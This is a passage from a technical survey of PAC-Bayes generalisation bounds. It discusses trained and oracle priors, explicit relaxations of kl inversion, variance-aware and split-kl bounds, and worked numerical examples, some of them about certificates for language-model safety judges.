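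For the Qwen3Guard judge with 8 billion parameters, one extra point of training error affects the bound as much as about 9 extra nats on Egida, or 13 bits of file length, and about 150 nats on BeaverTails, or 220 bits. These figures again use the test error in place of the training error. They fit Lamb and colleagues' finding that, on average, two bits gave lower certificates than four on the two small benchmarks, while four bits gave lower ones on the two large benchmarks.

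Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had found the same conflict with random networks. In some runs they reduced the weight of the divergence in the training objective, which lets the posterior move further from the prior. They also trained with Bayes by Backprop, an earlier method for networks with random weights. For the convolutional network on MNIST, with the prior centred on random weights, the results were:

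| Training method | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic PAC-Bayes objective | 0.217 | 0.051 |
| Same, with less weight on the divergence | 0.282 | 0.031 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.365 | 0.015 |
| Same, with less weight on the divergence | 0.497 | 0.011 |
| Ordinary training, fixed weights | none | 0.009 |

The predictor with the best certificate is the least accurate of these predictors, making more than five times as many mistakes as the ordinary network. This conflict between certificate and accuracy nearly disappears with a trained prior. The quadratic objective then gave a test error of 0.0104, close to the 0.0092 of ordinary training, although the prior had already been trained on half the data.

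### Estimating the divergence from training errors

Maurer and colleagues try to bound the error of accurate networks without simplifying them or training a prior. They study the Gibbs posterior, which minimises the Catoni bound and is proportional to the prior times exp(−B × training loss), with B = nβ. Physicists call B an inverse temperature. At B = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as B grows it concentrates on hypotheses that fit the training data.

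The divergence of a Gibbs posterior has a simple form. Let m(b) be the average training loss at inverse temperature b, and let Z(b) be the constant that makes the weights sum to one. The derivative of −log Z(b) is m(b), so −log Z(B) is the area under the curve of m from 0 to B. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(Q||P) = ∫₀^B [m(b) − m(B)] db

The divergence is therefore the area between the curve and its final height. If the training loss falls quickly as the temperature drops, the area is small. With random labels, the loss stays high for much longer, so the area is large even if the network eventually fits every label. Training errors at higher temperatures can therefore distinguish a network that has learned from one that has memorised, even if the final training error does not.

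The experiments used Langevin methods, which add random noise to gradient descent, to draw networks from the Gibbs posterior. Training was repeated at a series of inverse temperatures from 0 to 64,000, and the area was summed one interval at a time. These methods only approximate the Gibbs posterior. The available theory would require step sizes of around 10^(−7) to control the error, but the experiments used 0.005 to 0.01.

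Maurer and colleagues therefore calibrate the estimate. They train the same network on random labels, for which the true error in a two-class task is known to be 1/2. They look for the smallest factor to multiply the estimated divergence by so that the bound for random labels is at least 1/2 at every temperature. They then multiply the divergence for the true labels by the same factor.

In every case tested, the bound was above the test error for the true labels, and sometimes very close to it. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on only 8,000 binary MNIST examples, the bound was 0.0375 and the test error was 0.0317. For the much larger VGG-16 on binary CIFAR-10, the bound was 0.203, more than twice the test error of 0.090. The calibration factor was stable, at 0.75 ± 0.02 over ten random seeds for a fully connected network on MNIST.

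Still, the calibration can't replace a proof, because it assumes that the approximation error scales the divergence by the same factor for true and random labels, and that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight for random labels. The paper supports the first assumption only with an argument for simple linear models. Since the bound must allow an error of 1/2, the theorem implies only that the true divergence is at least as large as the calibrated one at the temperature that fixes the factor, and it could be much larger. For LeNet-5 the factor was 0.08, so the bound of 0.0375 uses less than a tenth of the estimated divergence.

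On the full ten-class MNIST task, Maurer and colleagues compare their bounds with the random-prior certificates of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. For the fully connected network, the bound fell from 0.316 to 0.247 and the test error from 0.092 to 0.034, so the gap between them hardly changed, from 0.223 to 0.213. For the convolutional network, the gap grew from 0.165 to 0.184. The bounds are lower because the networks are more accurate, not because the bounds are closer to the error.

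## What decides the size of the gap?

In the running example, the training error is 0.10 and the Seeger–Langford certificate is 0.184. The margin of 0.084 comes from the 27.1 nats in the numerator of the bound: 20 for the divergence, 4.1 for log(2√n) and 3.0 for log(1/δ). Setting the divergence to zero lowers the certificate to 0.140. The divergence accounts for 74% of the numerator but only about half of the margin, because each additional nat widens the margin by less than the one before.

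Extra confidence is cheap. Reducing the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% adds 3.9 nats and raises the certificate only to 0.191. How much the other terms matter depends on n and, far more, on the divergence:

| Case | n | KL(Q‖P) | log(2√n) | log(1/δ) | Share of the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample, good prior | 30 | 1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 16% |
| Running example | 1,000 | 20 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 74% |
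| Same divergence, more data | 1,000,000 | 20 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 65% |
| Dziugaite and Roy's smaller MNIST network | 55,000 | 5,144 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 99.8% |

### How the margin shrinks with more data

The right-hand side of the Seeger–Langford bound is y = [KL(Q||P) + log(2√n/δ)]/n. If the posterior makes no training errors, inverting kl gives a risk bound of 1 − e^(−y), which is about y when y is small. If the training error q is well above y, kl(q, p) is close to (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), so the margin p − q is about √(2q(1 − q)y). When KL(Q||P) is much larger than log(2√n/δ), the margin shrinks like KL(Q||P)/n for a predictor with almost no training errors and like √(KL(Q||P)/n) for one with a training error well above y.

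Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, derive a formula that shows both rates:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + y + √(y(y + 2r(Q)))

With no training errors it gives 2y, about twice the exact value. When r(Q) is much larger than y, the term √(2y·r(Q)) dominates. The rate changes when the expected number of training errors, n·r(Q), about equals the numerator in nats. The running example has 100 errors and 27 nats, so it is closer to the square-root rate.

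The margin shrinks much faster as n grows when the training error is zero than when it is 0.10. If n rises from 1,000 to 100,000 and the divergence stays at 20 nats, the margin falls by a factor of 11 at a training error of 0.10 (from 0.084 to 0.0074) and by a factor of 91 at a training error of zero (from 0.027 to 0.0003).

The divergence usually grows with n. In Alquier's examples with d parameters and a fixed prior, it grows like d log n, because more data determine each parameter more precisely. For a network that memorises random labels, the bound must allow an error of 1/2 at every sample size. The divergence must therefore grow at least in proportion to n, and more data do not tighten the certificate.

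### Why the prior matters more than the formula

Proving the conjectured kl bound would remove 4.15 nats from the running example. A prior that gave the posterior's hypotheses 63 times as much weight would remove the same amount, because log 63 is about 4.15. For a network with a divergence of thousands of nats, only a better prior can make a visible difference.

There is a limit to what a fixed prior can achieve. Let P* be the average of the learner's posteriors over all possible samples. For any prior P, the average divergence over samples splits into two parts:

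average of KL(Q||P) = average of KL(Q||P*) + KL(P*||P)

The first part is the mutual information between the sample and the hypothesis drawn from Q, which measures how much the learner's output depends on the sample, and no fixed prior can remove it. The second part is the amount a badly chosen prior adds, and it is zero when P = P*. Langford and Avrim Blum proposed P* as the prior in 2003, and Dziugaite and colleagues call it the oracle prior because computing it requires the unknown data distribution.

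### Training the prior on part of the data

As in the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the user can train the prior on one part of the data and compute the bound on the other. According to Alquier, Seeger was the first to do this, in his work on Gaussian processes. If the second part has n₂ examples and r₂(Q) is the empirical risk on them, the Seeger–Langford bound becomes

kl(r₂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + log(2√n₂/δ)] / n₂

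as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) writes it out. The posterior may still use all n examples.

Suppose the user in the running example uses 500 of the 1,000 examples to choose the prior, and the error on the other 500 is again 0.10. The divergence must then fall from 20 to 6.8 nats just to keep the certificate at 0.184. If it falls to 1 nat, the certificate is 0.161.

Dziugaite and colleagues asked whether such a split can beat even the oracle prior. They used a linear relaxation of the Catoni bound, which holds for a fixed β between 0 and 2:

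R(Q) ≤ [r(Q) + (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ))/(nβ)] / (1 − β/2)

Let I₀ be the average divergence from the oracle prior, and I_m the average divergence from the best prior that may depend on m of the examples. Let B be the average amount by which the empirical risk on the remaining examples exceeds that on the whole sample. The split gives an equal or lower bound on average exactly when

I₀/n − I_m/(n − m) ≥ βB + log(1/δ) × m/(n(n − m))

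If the right-hand side is negligible, using half the data to choose the prior helps only if it reduces the divergence by more than half. The examples in that half must therefore have an unusually strong influence on the final hypothesis.

Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a learning problem in which a data-dependent prior gives a much smaller bound than the oracle prior. Each of 100 inputs contains a clear signal and 1,000 coordinates of pure noise. The learner trains a linear classifier in one pass over the data, with a step size of 1/t at the t-th example, so noise from the first few examples has the largest effect on the weights. It then adds Gaussian noise to the weights. They report an average bound of at least about 1.1 with the oracle prior, and at most about 0.15 with the best prior that knows the first 24 examples. They conclude that a data-dependent prior can be essential for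 a non-vacuous bound.

With the printed variance of 4 for the added noise, the lower limit on the oracle-prior bound is only 0.32, not 1.1. With a variance of 1, the lower limit is 1.06 and the best split is again at 24 examples, so the example works after this correction. The upper limit with the data-dependent prior is then about 0.10.

The vacuous result also depends on the linear relaxation, which at least doubles the complexity term when there are no training errors. For the corrected example, the Seeger–Langford certificate averages at most 0.43 with the oracle prior and at most 0.09 with the prior based on 24 examples. Using data for the prior still makes a large difference, but under the tighter bound the certificate is not vacuous even with the best fixed prior.

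### What trained priors did for neural networks

For networks, nobody can compute the oracle prior, so Dziugaite and colleagues approximated it. They trained a network on all the data with stochastic gradient descent and centred a Gaussian posterior on its weights. They then centred the prior on the weights from a second run, which used only an initial fraction of the data. Both runs started from the same random weights and saw the same examples in the same order at the beginning. With equal variances, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the two sets of weights, and the bound divides it by the number of examples not used for the prior.

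The researchers tested two networks on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. In all three cases, the lowest certificate came from a prior based on some of the data. The best MNIST certificate was about 11%, compared with 46% from the compression method of Zhou and colleagues. Certificates became looser when the networks were trained to a lower training error. The researchers suggest that the extra optimisation moves the weights in ways that can't be predicted from the prior.

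To find out how much better an ideal prior would be, they also continued training priors on fresh examples after the initial fraction. Once that fraction reached 40%, the fresh examples no longer brought the prior closer to the final weights.

In another experiment they trained the posterior to minimise the bound directly. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 600 units, the averages over ten runs, with δ = 0.05, were:

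| Prior | Test error | Certificate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on random initial weights | 0.116 | 0.303 | 0.187 |
| Trained on 70% of the data | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.009 |

Working backwards from these values, with the test error in place of the unreported training error, gives a divergence of about 4,000 nats for the random prior and a few dozen at most for the trained one. The trained prior's leftover sample is less than a third as large, but its divergence is about a hundred times smaller.

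The random-prior result differs from that in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, which reported a test error of 0.014 and a certificate of 0.023 for the same architecture. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce those numbers, even after writing to the researchers who reported them. For a fully connected network with a random prior, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later reported a result much closer to that of Dziugaite and colleagues.

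On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network reached a certificate of about 0.23 and a test error of about 0.20, while ordinary training gave an error of about 0.16. Test errors and certificates both fell as the prior used more of the data, up to about 90%.

### Priors that use all the data

Splitting leaves fewer examples for the bound. Catoni found a way to improve the prior without a split, which he called localisation. It starts from an ordinary prior P and shifts its weight towards good hypotheses:

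P_γ(h) is proportional to P(h) × exp(−γR(h)), with γ > 0

This is a legitimate prior because the population risk R(h) does not depend on the sample. Suppose P spreads its weight evenly over a million hypotheses, of which ten have a risk of 0.05 and the rest a risk of 0.25. A posterior that puts all its weight on one of the ten has a divergence of 13.8 nats from P, but only 2.3 nats from P_γ with γ = 100. The bad hypotheses have almost no weight under P_γ, so almost all of the remaining divergence comes from choosing one of the ten good ones.

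The user cannot compute P_γ, because R(h) is unknown. Catoni proved that, with high probability, the divergence from P_γ is at most the divergence from a similar prior built with the empirical risks, plus some extra terms. This gives a computable bound that uses every example both to build the prior and to compute the bound. It has more parameters to set, and Alquier knows of no application to neural networks.

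In theory, localisation improves the rate. Alquier considers how far the learner's risk lies above that of the best available hypothesis. For a model with d parameters and favourable data, such as noiseless classification, the ordinary analysis bounds this excess at order d log(n)/n, and localisation reduces the bound to order d/n. The logarithm it removes comes from the divergence growing with n, so the improvement does not settle whether the Seeger–Langford bound needs its log(2√n) term.

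*Differential privacy* offers another way to reuse the data. A procedure for choosing the prior is η-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^η. Such a prior depends so little on each example that it behaves almost like a fixed one. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) shows that it can enter the Seeger–Langford bound if one replaces 2√n with 4√n and adds

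η²/2 + η√(log(4/δ)/(2n))

to the right-hand side. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the total correction is worth about 10 nats at n = 1,000 and about 340 nats at n = 60,000. That is too much for the running example, but small for a network whose divergence would otherwise be in the thousands.

### How much weight good predictors need

All these methods give more prior weight to hypotheses with low risk. *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) studies the lowest certificate that any posterior can reach for a fixed prior and sample. It shows that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, including both bounds here, this minimum depends only on how much prior weight falls on each level of training error.

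The posterior enters the bound only through its average training error and its divergence from the prior. If we redistribute a posterior's weight among hypotheses with the same training error in proportion to the prior, the average training error stays the same and the divergence cannot increase. The best posterior therefore only has to shift the prior's weight between levels of training error, and the number of parameters plays no direct role. This may explain why Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues saw no increase in the divergence as their networks grew.

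The average training error under the prior is a poor guide to the size of the certificate. With 500 examples, a prior that gives equal weight to a perfect hypothesis and one that errs half the time has an average error of 25% but leads to a certificate of 0.062. A prior with all its weight on one hypothesis with a 10% error gives 0.155. The first certificate is smaller because the posterior can move all its weight to the perfect hypothesis with a KL divergence from the prior of only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

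Picard-Weibel and colleagues also derive a quantitative condition. They use an older linear bound that Catoni published in 2004:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + [KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ)]/(nβ) + β/8

To reach a certificate of G with this bound, the prior must give hypotheses with a training error of at most G/(1 − a) a total weight of at least

(a/δ) × exp(−2nG²)

for every a between 0 and 1. With 60,000 examples, δ = 0.035, a target of 1.5% and a = 0.1, hypotheses with a training error of at most 1.67% need a weight of at least 5.3 × 10^(−12). (The paper prints 1.65%.)

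An uninformed prior can easily fail to meet this seemingly tiny requirement. The paper describes a prior that sorts the digits perfectly into 20 equal clusters, two for each digit, and then labels each cluster with a random digit. A single wrong label causes an error of 5%, so only the fully correct labelling meets the requirement, and its prior weight is 10^(−20).

However, this threshold does not apply to the Seeger–Langford bound. A posterior on the one correct labelling has a divergence of 46 nats and makes no training errors, so its Seeger–Langford certificate is 0.09%, well below the 1.5% target. Even with 100 clusters, the certificate would be only 0.4%. The 2004 bound sets a much higher threshold because it shrinks only like the square root of KL(Q||P)/n, whatever the training error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would have weaker requirements, but leave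 those requirements open. Their general result that a tight certificate needs a prior with enough weight on good hypotheses still holds.

Finding such a prior for a deep network without looking at data is difficult. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that in very wide and deep networks, the usual Gaussian weights produce outputs that hardly depend on the input. Priors based on description length do better, which they attribute to the idea, from outside PAC-Bayes theory, that compressible networks generalise well.

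No prior can be good for every problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a uniform prior over all functions from a finite set of inputs to k labels. Among the functions that fit the training data, each label is equally common at every unseen input. A predictor that draws one of them at random is therefore no better than guessing there, however many examples it has fitted.

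### When a large certificate means poor generalisation

In that last case, the PAC-Bayes certificate is high because the learner has learned nothing about new inputs. With 10 labels and 1,000 different training inputs, the functions that fit the data have a total prior weight of 10^(−1000), which gives a divergence of 2,303 nats. Catoni's bound for zero training error is then 0.9003 with δ = 0.05, and the predictor's error rate on unseen inputs is exactly 0.9.

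The linear classifier of Dziugaite and colleagues shows that the opposite also happens. In the corrected version, its error is below one in a million, yet the Seeger–Langford certificate can be about 0.43 with the oracle prior. The same posterior gets a certificate of about 0.09 when the prior can depend on 24 examples. The classifier generalises equally well in both calculations, so the difference comes only from the choice of prior and the data split. The oracle prior has the smallest average divergence of any fixed prior, so a large certificate does not prove that the prior was poorly chosen. The noise in the weights depends strongly on the sample, which increases the divergence but hardly affects the predictions.

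A loose certificate alone therefore doesn't show that a predictor overfits. The Seeger–Langford inequality can never establish overfitting, because the range of population risks it allows always includes the training error.

Comparisons under the same prior are more informative, but only when the differences are large, as Dziugaite and Roy's experiments showed. To test whether the prior causes the gap, one can keep the predictor fixed and recompute the certificate with a prior trained on part of the data. If the certificate drops sharply, the original prior caused much of the gap. If it stays high, the predictor may generalise badly, or the new prior may still be too far from the predictor.

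Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that a low certificate from a trained prior confirms that the network behind the prior generalises, but does not explain why.

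## How do they compare with other PAC-Bayes bounds?

Many PAC-Bayes bounds are the Seeger–Langford bound with kl replaced by a simpler function that is never larger. This gives an explicit formula for the certificate, but with the same constants, the formula can't give a lower value than kl inversion. A tighter bound has to use different quantities, such as the individual losses instead of their average, or another measure of how far the posterior is from the prior.

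### Explicit formulas

Write q for the empirical Gibbs risk, p for the upper limit on the population risk and, as before, y for the right-hand side of the Seeger–Langford bound. The derivative of kl(q, p) with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so for p above q

kl(q, p) = ∫_q^p (t − q)/(t(1 − t)) dt

Replacing the denominator with something larger gives a simpler function below kl. Since t(1 − t) is at most 1/4, kl(q, p) is at least 2(p − q)², which is Pinsker's inequality. Solving 2(p − q)² ≤ y gives McAllester's square-root bound with better constants than his own:

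p ≤ q + √(y/2)

The denominator is also at most p, so kl(q, p) is at least (p − q)²/(2p). Solving for p again gives the quadratic bound, which already appeared in the previous section:

p ≤ q + y + √(2qy + y²)

The same inequality leads to a bound with a free parameter. It implies p ≤ q + √(2py), and √(2py) is at most λp/2 + y/λ for any λ above 0. For λ below 2, rearranging gives the PAC-Bayes-λ bound, which Thiemann and colleagues published in 2017:

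p ≤ (q + y/λ)/(1 − λ/2)

The λ form looks like the linear relaxation of the Catoni bound in the previous section, but its y contains log(2√n), and it holds for all λ at once, so the user may choose λ after seeing the data. The best choice, λ = 2/(1 + √(1 + 2q/y)), gives exactly the quadratic bound. The λ form is still useful for training, because for a fixed λ the learner only has to minimise q + KL(Q||P)/(nλ).

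The second inequality is stronger than Pinsker's only when p, the value of the certificate, is below 1/4. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* states the condition for the population risk instead, which isn't quite right. For example, with a training error of 0.20 and y = 0.1, the quadratic bound is 0.524, which is looser than the square-root bound of 0.424, even if the population risk is 0.21 and therefore below 1/4.

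The same paper adds two tighter formulas. The first uses the fact that t(1 − t) is at most p(1 − q), which puts an extra factor of 1 − q in the denominator of the quadratic inequality. The second improves a relaxation that Tolstikhin and Seldin used in 2013, q + 2y + √(2qy), by removing one y:

p ≤ q + y + √(2qy)

With no training errors, this gives y, which is almost exact and half as large as the quadratic bound. The table compares the formulas for the running example, for the same y with no training errors, and for values typical of a safety judge on a small benchmark.

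| Formula | q = 0.10, y = 0.0271 | q = 0, y = 0.0271 | q = 0.158, y = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kl inversion | 0.184 | 0.027 | 0.360 |
| Quadratic with extra factor 1 − q | 0.198 | 0.054 | 0.427 |
| q + y + √(2qy) | 0.201 | 0.027 | 0.437 |
| Quadratic, or λ form with the best λ | 0.206 | 0.054 | 0.464 |
| Square root | 0.216 | 0.116 | 0.383 |
| q + 2y + √(2qy) | 0.228 | 0.054 | 0.538 |

No explicit formula is best everywhere. According to the paper's map of all combinations of q and y, the best one is always the square-root bound or one of the two new formulas. A user could take the lowest of the three without splitting δ, because they all follow from the same inequality, but kl inversion would still give a bound at least as low.

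### Why the ranking changed for safety judges

Lamb and colleagues compared several formulas on their language-model judges. On average, the square-root bounds were looser than the Catoni bound for all β by about 0.015, and the quadratic and λ bounds by about 0.069. It may seem surprising that the quadratic bound was looser than the square-root bounds, since it is usually presented as the refinement. They attribute the gaps to a penalty that scales like √(KL(Q||P)/n), but the square-root bounds have exactly this penalty, so it can't explain why they were tighter than the quadratic and λ bounds.

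The threshold at 1/4 explains the order better. On Egida, the smallest benchmark, all certificates for the LoRA-GT judges are above 1/4, so the square-root bound should be closer to kl inversion. On BeaverTails, the largest, they are all below 1/4 and the order should be reversed. We can check this for the Qwen3Guard judge with 8 billion parameters, using its test error in place of the unreported training error to work back to y:

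| Benchmark | Certificate | Excess of square-root bound | Excess of quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 0.360 | 0.023 | 0.104 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.265 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| Aegis | 0.178 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| BeaverTails | 0.169 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Average | | 0.015 | 0.037 |

The quadratic bound is closer on both large benchmarks, but the differences there are tiny, so the average depends mostly on the small benchmarks. The first average matches the published one, and the second is about half of it. Lamb and colleagues don't say which adaptors they averaged over. Adaptors with longer descriptions have higher certificates, so including them could account for the rest. For the same judge with LoRA-XS, a less compressed adaptor, the Aegis certificate is 0.393 and the quadratic bound exceeds it by about 0.15.

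### Training with a looser formula

Relaxations are mainly useful for training, because gradient descent is simplest with an explicit formula to differentiate. Even so, one can differentiate the exact certificate. It is the p that solves kl(q, p) = y, and differentiating both sides gives

∇p = [p(1 − p)/(p − q)] × (β∇q + ∇y)

Germain and colleagues used a special case of the formula in 2009, and *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* gives the general version. The formula's β is the best Catoni parameter for the current posterior, so a small gradient step on the exact certificate goes in the same direction as a step on the Catoni bound with that β.

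When a relaxed bound is used for training, its value matters less than how it weighs training error against divergence. In the running example, the exact weight β is 0.707, while the quadratic bound gives 0.514 and the square-root bound gives 0.466, so both relaxations put too much weight on staying close to the prior.

The researchers tested three objectives on MNIST, using a network with 600 units in each hidden layer and a prior centred on random weights. They trained on a smooth loss, a bounded version of cross-entropy, and then certified the error rate by kl inversion. The error rate was several times larger than the smooth loss, so training gave the error rate too little weight. In a second experiment, they corrected this by multiplying the smooth loss by the observed ratio of error rate to smooth loss. In a third, they also tuned the weight of the divergence by hand. The table gives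 the certificates for the error rate.

| Training objective | Smooth loss | Rescaled to error rate | Divergence weight also tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bound | 0.425 | 0.345 | 0.315 |
| q + y + √(2qy) | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.315 |
| Exact gradient | 0.356 | 0.325 | 0.315 |

In the first experiment, a relaxation did better than the exact gradient. The paper's explanation is that the relaxation gives the divergence too little weight, which happens to offset the mismatch between the two losses. The reported results don't support this. At the final training loss of 0.050 and divergence of 0.065 nats per example, the relaxation gives the divergence more weight relative to the loss (0.90) than the exact gradient does (0.75), so the reason for its better result is unclear. The last column shows that the choice of formula hardly matters once the weight is right.

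On CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error rate of 0.9, the exact gradient gave certificates between 0.74 and 0.76 for small networks of four or five layers. The other two objectives failed on the five-layer network because training never moved the posterior away from the prior. The paper calls these the first non-vacuous certificates for neural networks on CIFAR-10. That claim can only hold for priors chosen without data, since Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already published a certificate of 0.181 with a trained prior.

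### Bounds that use the variance

The proof of the Seeger–Langford bound treats every loss like a coin flip, so the bound can't benefit from a smaller variance. *Empirical Bernstein* bounds can. For one predictor fixed in advance, with a loss between 0 and 1 and a sample variance of v, such a bound is

p ≤ q + √(2v·log(2/δ)/n) + 7·log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

as Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, state it. Take 1,000 held-out examples, an average loss of 0.10 and δ = 0.05. For the earlier example of a loss that stays between 0.05 and 0.15, the bound is at most about 0.113, compared with 0.125 from the Chernoff bound. For an error rate of 0.10 it is 0.134, so here the Chernoff bound is tighter.

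Tolstikhin and Seldin extended this approach to PAC-Bayes in 2013. They use the data to bound the unknown variance, then insert that bound into a Bernstein bound for the risk. Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, explain that this helps little in classification because the variance of the 0–1 loss is close to zero only if the error rate is close to 0 or 1. Tolstikhin and Seldin didn't claim an advantage for classification either.

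Mhammedi and colleagues get around this by comparing the posterior with a reference predictor. They train the reference on one half of the data and, on the other half, subtract its loss from the loss of each hypothesis in the posterior. Under the 0–1 loss, the difference is 0 whenever the hypothesis and the reference are both right or both wrong. If the learning algorithm is stable, so that training on half the data gives nearly the same predictor, most differences are 0 and their variance is small, even when both predictors make many mistakes. They still have to bound the reference's own risk, but this bound concerns a single predictor and has no divergence term.

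Their main tool is a modified Bernstein inequality. For a random quantity X that is at most 1, and any η between 0 and 1,

E[exp(η(E[X] − X − c_η·X²))] ≤ 1, with c_η = (−log(1 − η) − η)/η

This inequality contains X² itself, which the user can measure, instead of the unknown mean of X² that appears in the usual inequality. It is called "un-expected" because the square is taken outside the expectation. The short proof starts from the fact that, for these X and η, exp(−ηX − η·c_η·X²) is at most 1 − ηX. Averaging both sides and applying 1 − ηE[X] ≤ exp(−ηE[X]) gives the result. Mhammedi and colleagues also prove that no smaller c_η works for every distribution.

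To use all the data, they repeat the comparison with the two halves swapped. This requires two priors, P₁ and P₂, one trained on each half. Let V be the average squared difference between the losses of the posterior and the reference, and V′ the reference's average squared loss. For a grid of m values of η and ν, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + min_η {c_η·V + [KL(Q||P₁) + KL(Q||P₂) + 2·log(m/δ)]/(ηn)} + min_ν {c_ν·V′ + log(m/δ)/(νn)}

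When the differences are small, the first minimum shrinks roughly like 1/n, apart from any growth in the divergences. The second minimum shrinks only like 1/√n unless the reference makes almost no errors, but it contains no divergence.

The bound depends on stability. Suppose there are 100,000 examples, the posterior and the reference each err on 10% of them, the two divergences add up to 2,000 nats and δ is 0.05. The bound is 0.147 if exactly one of the posterior and the reference is right on 1% of the examples, and 0.182 if this happens on 10%. Mhammedi and colleagues also derive a kl bound that uses the same two priors, and it gives 0.171 in both cases.

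### The split-kl bound

The kl bound handles differences between two predictors' losses badly. These differences take the values −1, 0 and 1, so one has to rescale them to 0, 1/2 and 1. The proof then treats the middle value as if it were a coin flip, which makes two predictors that always agree look as noisy as two that never do.

Wu and Seldin avoid this by splitting the difference into two parts. The first is 1 if the posterior is wrong and the reference is right, the second is 1 in the opposite case, and each is 0 otherwise. kl works well for such binary values. The split-kl bound is the upper kl inverse of the first part minus the lower kl inverse of the second. Because δ has to cover two bounds, log(2√n/δ) becomes log(4√n/δ) in the PAC-Bayes version.

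The table compares the inequalities for two predictors fixed in advance, with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Both predictors make the same number of mistakes on the sample, so the observed difference in their error rates is zero, and the numbers are upper limits on the true difference. In the first case, only the first predictor is right on 1% of the examples, and only the second is right on another 1%. In the second case, exactly one predictor is right on each example.

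| Inequality | One is right on 2% of examples | One is right on every example |
|---|---|---|
| kl, rescaled | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.029 | 0.103 |
| Un-expected Bernstein | 0.016 | 0.103 |
| Split-kl | 0.017 | 0.086 |

Wu and Seldin found the same pattern in simulations with 100 examples. Split-kl was close to the best inequality at both extremes and beat all the others in part of the range between them.

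### How much of the gain remains with equal priors?

Mhammedi and colleagues tested their bound on linear classifiers for eight standard data sets, and it was lower than the Seeger–Langford bound on six of them. For Adult, with 24,130 training examples, their bound was 0.195 and the Seeger–Langford bound was 0.234. For Mushroom, with 6,500, the values were 0.018 and 0.055. Their bound was higher on the two smallest data sets. For Haberman, with 244 examples, it was 0.521 and the Seeger–Langford bound was 0.411. The reference predictors for these two data sets had too few examples to be stable.

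This comparison favours the new bound because that bound used priors trained on each half of the data, while the Seeger–Langford bound used a fixed Gaussian prior. Mhammedi and colleagues report that trained priors also substantially improve the other bounds. When Wu and Seldin repeated the experiment with trained priors for every method, the kl, un-expected Bernstein and split-kl bounds performed about equally well.

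A variance-aware bound may add little once the prior is trained, because it mainly reduces the part of the margin that grows with the divergence, and a trained prior has already made the divergence small. The two improvements also tend to be used together, since the reference predictor has to be trained on part of the data, and that part can also be used to train a prior without setting aside more data. Using the variance should therefore help most when predictions are stable but the divergence stays large even with a trained prior.

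Variance-aware bounds also differ in tightness. In experiments on weighted majority votes, Wu and Seldin replaced an empirical Bernstein-type bound with the un-expected Bernstein and split-kl bounds. Both gave consistently lower values, which were comparable to those of kl-based bounds and sometimes lower.

In 2023, Biggs and Guedj extended the comparison with a reference by using information about how difficult each example is. Some examples are hard for almost any predictor, and the losses on them add variance that depends little on the posterior. Accounting for this difficulty leaves a quantity with lower variance to bound.

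The limit that Foong and colleagues proved for comparators does not apply to these bounds, because the bounds use the pattern of individual losses as well as the training error and the divergence.

### Replacing the divergence

*Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* changes the penalty itself. Let w(h) = Q(h)/P(h) be the factor by which the posterior changes the prior weight of a hypothesis. The new measure of distance is

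D = E_P[|w − 1| × √log(1 + c²(w − 1)²)], with c = √(2n)/δ

and the bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, is

R(Q) − r(Q) ≤ [√2·D + 2 + √log(2√n/δ)]/√n

The proof first splits the posterior's average gap between the two risks into the prior's average gap and a remainder. The prior doesn't depend on the data, so a standard inequality bounds its average gap. The remainder is the prior average of the product of the gap and w − 1, where w − 1 is zero wherever the posterior gives the same weight as the prior. The Fenchel–Young inequality, ab ≤ F(a) + F*(b) for a convex function F and its conjugate F*, then separates this product into a term that depends on w and a term that depends on the gap. With F*(b) proportional to exp(b²/(4n)), where b is n times the gap, the term that depends on w becomes D.

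The new bound uses the Fenchel–Young inequality instead of change of measure, the step that produces KL(Q||P) in the general theorem. Foong and colleagues' optimality result assumes that step, so it doesn't cover the new bound.

The new bound improves only the asymptotic order, and its constants are large. With 1,000 examples and a total failure probability of 5%, it adds 0.152 to the training error even if Q equals P. If the posterior in the running example is a single hypothesis with prior probability e^(−20), the new bound is 0.756, compared with 0.184 for Seeger–Langford.

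The new bound is tighter when a tiny part of the posterior causes almost all of the divergence. We can put numbers on the paper's two-hypothesis example. Suppose the posterior puts probability 0.001 on a hypothesis whose prior probability is only 0.001 × e^(−1,000,000). The divergence is 1,000 nats, although the total variation distance is only 0.001. With 1,000 examples and a training error of 0.10, Seeger–Langford gives 0.766 and the new bound gives 0.315.

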